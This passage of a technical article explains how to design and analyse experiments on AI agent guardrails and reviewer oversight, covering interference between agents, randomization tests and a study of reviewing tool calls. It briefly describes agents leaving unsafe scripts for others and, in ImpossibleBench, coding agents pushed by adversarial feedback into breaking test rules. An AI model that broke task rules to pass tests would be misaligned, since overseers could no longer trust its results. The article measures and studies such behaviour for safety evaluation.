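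The difference is even smaller than the two violations that the guardrail prevents in its own agent. Each guarded agent shares the folder with four unguarded agents, while each unguarded agent shares it with only three other unguarded agents, so each guarded agent runs one more unsafe script.

The estimated effect can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the agents commit no violations of their own, and the guardrail only stops them from leaving scripts. If four of the eight agents are guarded, each guarded agent has four violations and each unguarded agent has three. The guardrail appears harmful, although giving it to all eight agents would reduce violations from seven per agent to none.

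Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose each of eight agents has one risky job, and guarded agents pass their jobs to unguarded ones, which do them. If four agents are guarded and each passes its job to a different unguarded agent, the guarded agents have no violations and the unguarded ones have two each. The difference is −2 violations per agent, although the total number of violations hasn't changed. If all eight were guarded, no agent could do the risky jobs, so the effect of full deployment would be −1 violation per agent.

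### Fisher's test survives, but the posterior doesn't

Fisher's test remains valid for the hypothesis that the assignment changes nothing, meaning that every run would have the same score under every allocation. Under this hypothesis, the analyst can still recompute the difference in means for all 70 allocations, even if the agents share a folder. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) makes this point and adds that the test fails for hypotheses that don't determine every missing score, such as the hypothesis of no spillovers.

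In the first version of the example, only one of the 70 allocations gives a difference as low as −1, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The developer can conclude that the guardrail changed something, but not that it helped. With the guardrail that only stops scripts, the p-value would be 1/70 in the harmful direction, even though giving that guardrail to every agent would eliminate all violations.

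A posterior also requires the missing scores under effects other than zero. Bayesian randomization inference (BRI) with a constant-effect model fills in each missing score from the same agent's observed score. If the effect is −1, every agent would score 5 without the guardrail and 4 with it, so all 70 allocations produce the observed difference and the likelihood is 1. For any other effect, only the actual allocation produces that difference, so the likelihood is 1/70.

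If the developer starts with equal weight on each whole-number effect from −9 to 0, her posterior probability is 0.89 for an effect of −1 and 0.01 for −9, the true effect of full deployment. She would be even more confident in the wrong answer if there were more agents in the folder.

### Remedies and their costs

The developer can isolate the runs by giving each a fresh environment with its own files and memory, as Anthropic recommends. This is usually easy in an offline test, but it measures a different effect. Isolated agents would have two violations each without the guardrail and none with it, so the effect would be −2 instead of −9. That figure is right if the product's agents work alone, but not if they share a folder.

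Isolating the arms is harder when they share training data. *BAFF* (2026), a study of online advertising auctions, first sent all traffic to a single reference model for two days, so that its training data contained no logs from other models. It then split the traffic equally between five versions for three days. Few developers would want to send all their users to an untested safety measure for two days.

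If agents affect only others in the same workspace, the developer can give the guardrail to every agent in a workspace or to none. Agents average zero violations in guarded workspaces and nine in the others, so the difference in means equals the effect of full deployment. But the workspace is then the unit of randomization, so 80 agents in ten workspaces count as only ten units.

**Alternating over time.** If every agent uses the same memory, there are no separate groups to assign. The developer can instead randomly assign the whole system to an arm in each period, but effects from one period may carry over to the next.

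For example, suppose agents run only the scripts that others left during the previous hour. If the developer tosses a coin every hour, the previous hour's arm is unrelated to the current one. The average difference is then −2, which misses the spillover completely. If she tosses a coin every eight hours, only the first hour of each period has this problem, and the average difference is −8.1. Leaving out that hour gives the correct −9, but eight-hour periods give her only three units a day instead of 24.

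**Modelling exposure.** The developer can also keep assigning agents separately and model how each score depends on the others' arms. In the folder example, a simple rule is

missing score = observed score + θ × (change in own arm) + γ × (change in number of guarded neighbours).

Here θ is the effect of an agent's own guardrail, and γ is the effect of guarding one more neighbour. Their true values are −2 and −1, so the effect of full deployment is θ + 7γ = −9. Huch and colleagues define only two potential outcomes per unit, so this rule goes beyond their method. But it determines every score under every allocation, which a randomization distribution requires.

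A single folder with four guarded agents isn't enough to estimate both θ and γ. Each guarded agent has three guarded neighbours and each unguarded agent has four, so the difference in means estimates only θ − γ. The observed difference of −1 fits θ = −2 and γ = −1, but also θ = −1 and γ = 0, or θ = 0 and γ = 1. The effect of full deployment would be −9, −1 and +7 respectively.

To separate the two effects, the developer needs a randomized saturation design, in which several workspaces have different shares of guarded agents. If two of the eight agents are guarded in some workspaces and six in others, the unguarded agents average seven violations each in the first group and three in the second. Four more guarded neighbours prevent four violations per unguarded agent, so γ is −1.

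The exposure model could still be wrong, for instance if agents in different workspaces also exchange messages. When the developer doesn't know which runs affect each other, *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) suggests modelling how outcomes change over time instead of mapping the connections. The paper cautions that strong time trends can make this approach fail.

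The developer can test for spillovers without modelling their size. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) does this by defining an artificial experiment within the real one, in which the hypothesis determines every missing score the test needs. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) gives a simple version for households, which also works for workspaces.

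Suppose the developer picks five of ten workspaces at random and guards one agent in each. She then picks one unguarded agent at random from every workspace. If there are no spillovers, these ten agents would have the same scores whichever five workspaces she had picked, so she can compare the two groups of five under each of the 252 possible choices. In the folder example, the picked agents each have eight violations where a neighbour is guarded and nine elsewhere, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/252.

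The test is exact but uses only ten of the 80 scores, so it can easily miss a weak or irregular spillover. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) warns that failing to reject doesn't show that there are no spillovers. A developer should therefore base the design on what she knows about the system. She can isolate the runs if the product keeps agents separate, but she should assign whole workspaces if it lets agents share them.

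### Randomizing inside a single run

None of these remedies removes interference within a run. If a reviewer corrects an early tool call, the agent's later calls may change, and all the calls lead to one final outcome. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed for this situation. Each time the agent reaches an eligible decision, such as a proposed tool call, the software makes a new random draw and intervenes with probability 1/2.

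The effect of an intervention depends on what happens later in the run. In an invented example, an agent makes two tool calls and succeeds 50% of the time with no review, 70% if a reviewer checks either call alone, and 80% if the reviewer checks both. Sawarni and colleagues define three estimands (quantities to estimate) that have different values in this example.

| Estimand | What it compares | Value in the example |
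|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomized continuation | Reviewing the current call or not, with later reviews still random | 75% − 60% = 15 points for the first call |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | Reviewing the current call or not, with no later reviews | 70% − 50% = 20 points for the first call |
| Policy gain | Following a review rule throughout the run or never reviewing | 80% − 50% = 30 points for reviewing every call |

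A developer choosing a review rule needs the policy gain, which she can't get by adding up the effects of single reviews. The two 20-point effects here add up to 40 points, but the policy gain is 30.

Random assignment ensures that each review is independent of the agent's future potential outcomes, given the history so far. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that runs do not interfere with each other. This assumption is reasonable if each run has its own simulated environment, but it would fail for deployed agents that share a memory.

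To estimate the blip with randomized continuation, they use augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). Machine-learning models predict the final outcome from the history, with and without an intervention at the current decision. If these predictions are m₁ and m₀, Y is the actual outcome, A is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, and e is the known probability of intervening, the score for the decision is

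m₁ − m₀ + (A/e) × (Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e)) × (Y − m₀).

The estimated effect for a group of decisions, such as all order cancellations, is the group's average score. Because e is known, bad predictions don't bias the score. Suppose the models predict a 70% chance of success with review and 60% without, but the true chances are 80% and 60%. Reviewed decisions then have an average score of 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, and unreviewed ones average 0.1. The overall average is 0.2, which is the true effect.

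The other two estimands concern runs with fewer reviews than those in the experiment, or with different ones. Sawarni and colleagues estimate them with structural nested mean models, which describe how the average effect of an intervention depends on the history. G-estimation adjusts the final outcome for later interventions, then estimates the effect of the current one. These estimates can be biased if the model of the effects is wrong.

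For all three estimands, they combine the decisions within each run before calculating a confidence interval. The estimates use the known assignment probabilities, but the intervals rely on treating the runs as independent draws from a larger population.

### What Sawarni and colleagues found

| Benchmark | Intervention | Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | Review of a tool call | Task success | 2,280 per agent |
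| ToolSandbox | Review of a tool call | Score for completing the task correctly | 3,096 per agent |
| ImpossibleBench | Adversarial feedback after a failed attempt | Detected rule violation | 1,218 analysed |

In τ-bench Retail, a customer-service agent looks up accounts and changes orders. One agent used GPT-5 nano and another used Claude Haiku 5.5, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed their calls. For the GPT-5 nano agent, review increased success both for calls that read the database and for calls that changed it. The effect was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but the interval for changing payments included zero. For the Haiku agent, the average effect on read calls was close to zero, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

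Sawarni and colleagues also estimated the gain from nine review rules for the GPT-5 nano agent, each covering one type of call. They checked the estimates by running the agent 456 times under each rule. Both methods showed a gain for all nine rules, and the direct estimate was inside the model's interval for eight. The check took 4,104 runs, whereas the model-based estimates reused the 2,280 runs from the original experiment. This is good evidence that the model worked in τ-bench Retail, but it doesn't validate the separate model for ToolSandbox.

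In ToolSandbox, the agents use tools on a simulated phone. Reviewing the GPT-5 nano agent's calls for time and calculations raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within this group, reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if review had no effect anywhere, about two of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero. They recommend retesting promising groups in a new trial.

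ImpossibleBench is the closest of the three to a safety evaluation. It gives a coding agent tasks in which some tests may contradict each other, and the intervention encouraged the agent to break the rules. This encouragement increased violations more when the agent had few attempts left or had already passed most of the tests. Sawarni and colleagues left out 18 of the 1,236 runs because they had no final outcome. That is too few to matter much unless nearly all came from one kind of feedback.

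All three experiments used fairly small models. Sawarni and colleagues note that the effects might shrink or follow a different pattern with more capable agents.

### A likelihood for repeated coin tosses

Sawarni and colleagues report confidence intervals rather than posteriors. A randomization-based likelihood is straightforward if the analyst uses only one decision from each run, such as the first proposed order cancellation. The agent's history up to that decision is already fixed when the coin is tossed, and the later coin tosses can count as part of the run, like the random numbers used to sample the agent's answers. The decision then has two potential outcomes, one with review and one without.

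Branson and Bind show how to analyse coin-toss assignments conditional on the number of treated units. With fair coins, every allocation with that number treated is equally likely, so the urn likelihood applies to pass-or-fail outcomes. The analyst could also use Leavitt's normal likelihood with Neyman's variance estimate. In an invented example, 200 runs reach a first cancellation, and the software reviews 100 of them. If 70 reviewed and 55 unreviewed runs succeed, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.8. With a flat prior, the probability that review helps is 0.99.

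This approach discards all the other decisions. To use them, the analyst would need a treatment effect model for whole sequences of coin tosses. A run with ten decisions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and the model would have to give the final outcome for each one. It would also have to predict which calls the agent would have proposed after different tosses and when the agent would have stopped, because these determine the number of tosses. The structural nested mean models don't predict all this, because they describe average effects rather than the missing outcome of each run.

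Fisher's test avoids this difficulty if the hypothesis is that reviews change nothing, including the agent's later calls. The decisions in each run would then be the same however the coins landed, so the analyst can simulate new tosses of all the coins on a computer.

The most practical way to get a posterior that uses every decision is to use a normal likelihood centred on the AIPW estimate. For the timestamp result, that estimate is 6.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.9. A developer who expected reviews to change scores by only a few points in either direction might use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Her posterior mean would then be 2.2 points, and the probability that reviewing timestamp calls helps would be 0.91. The prior has a large influence, which is reasonable for a result picked out from 49 groups. This posterior describes the effect when later reviews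 are still random, so it doesn't measure how much she would gain by always reviewing timestamp calls.
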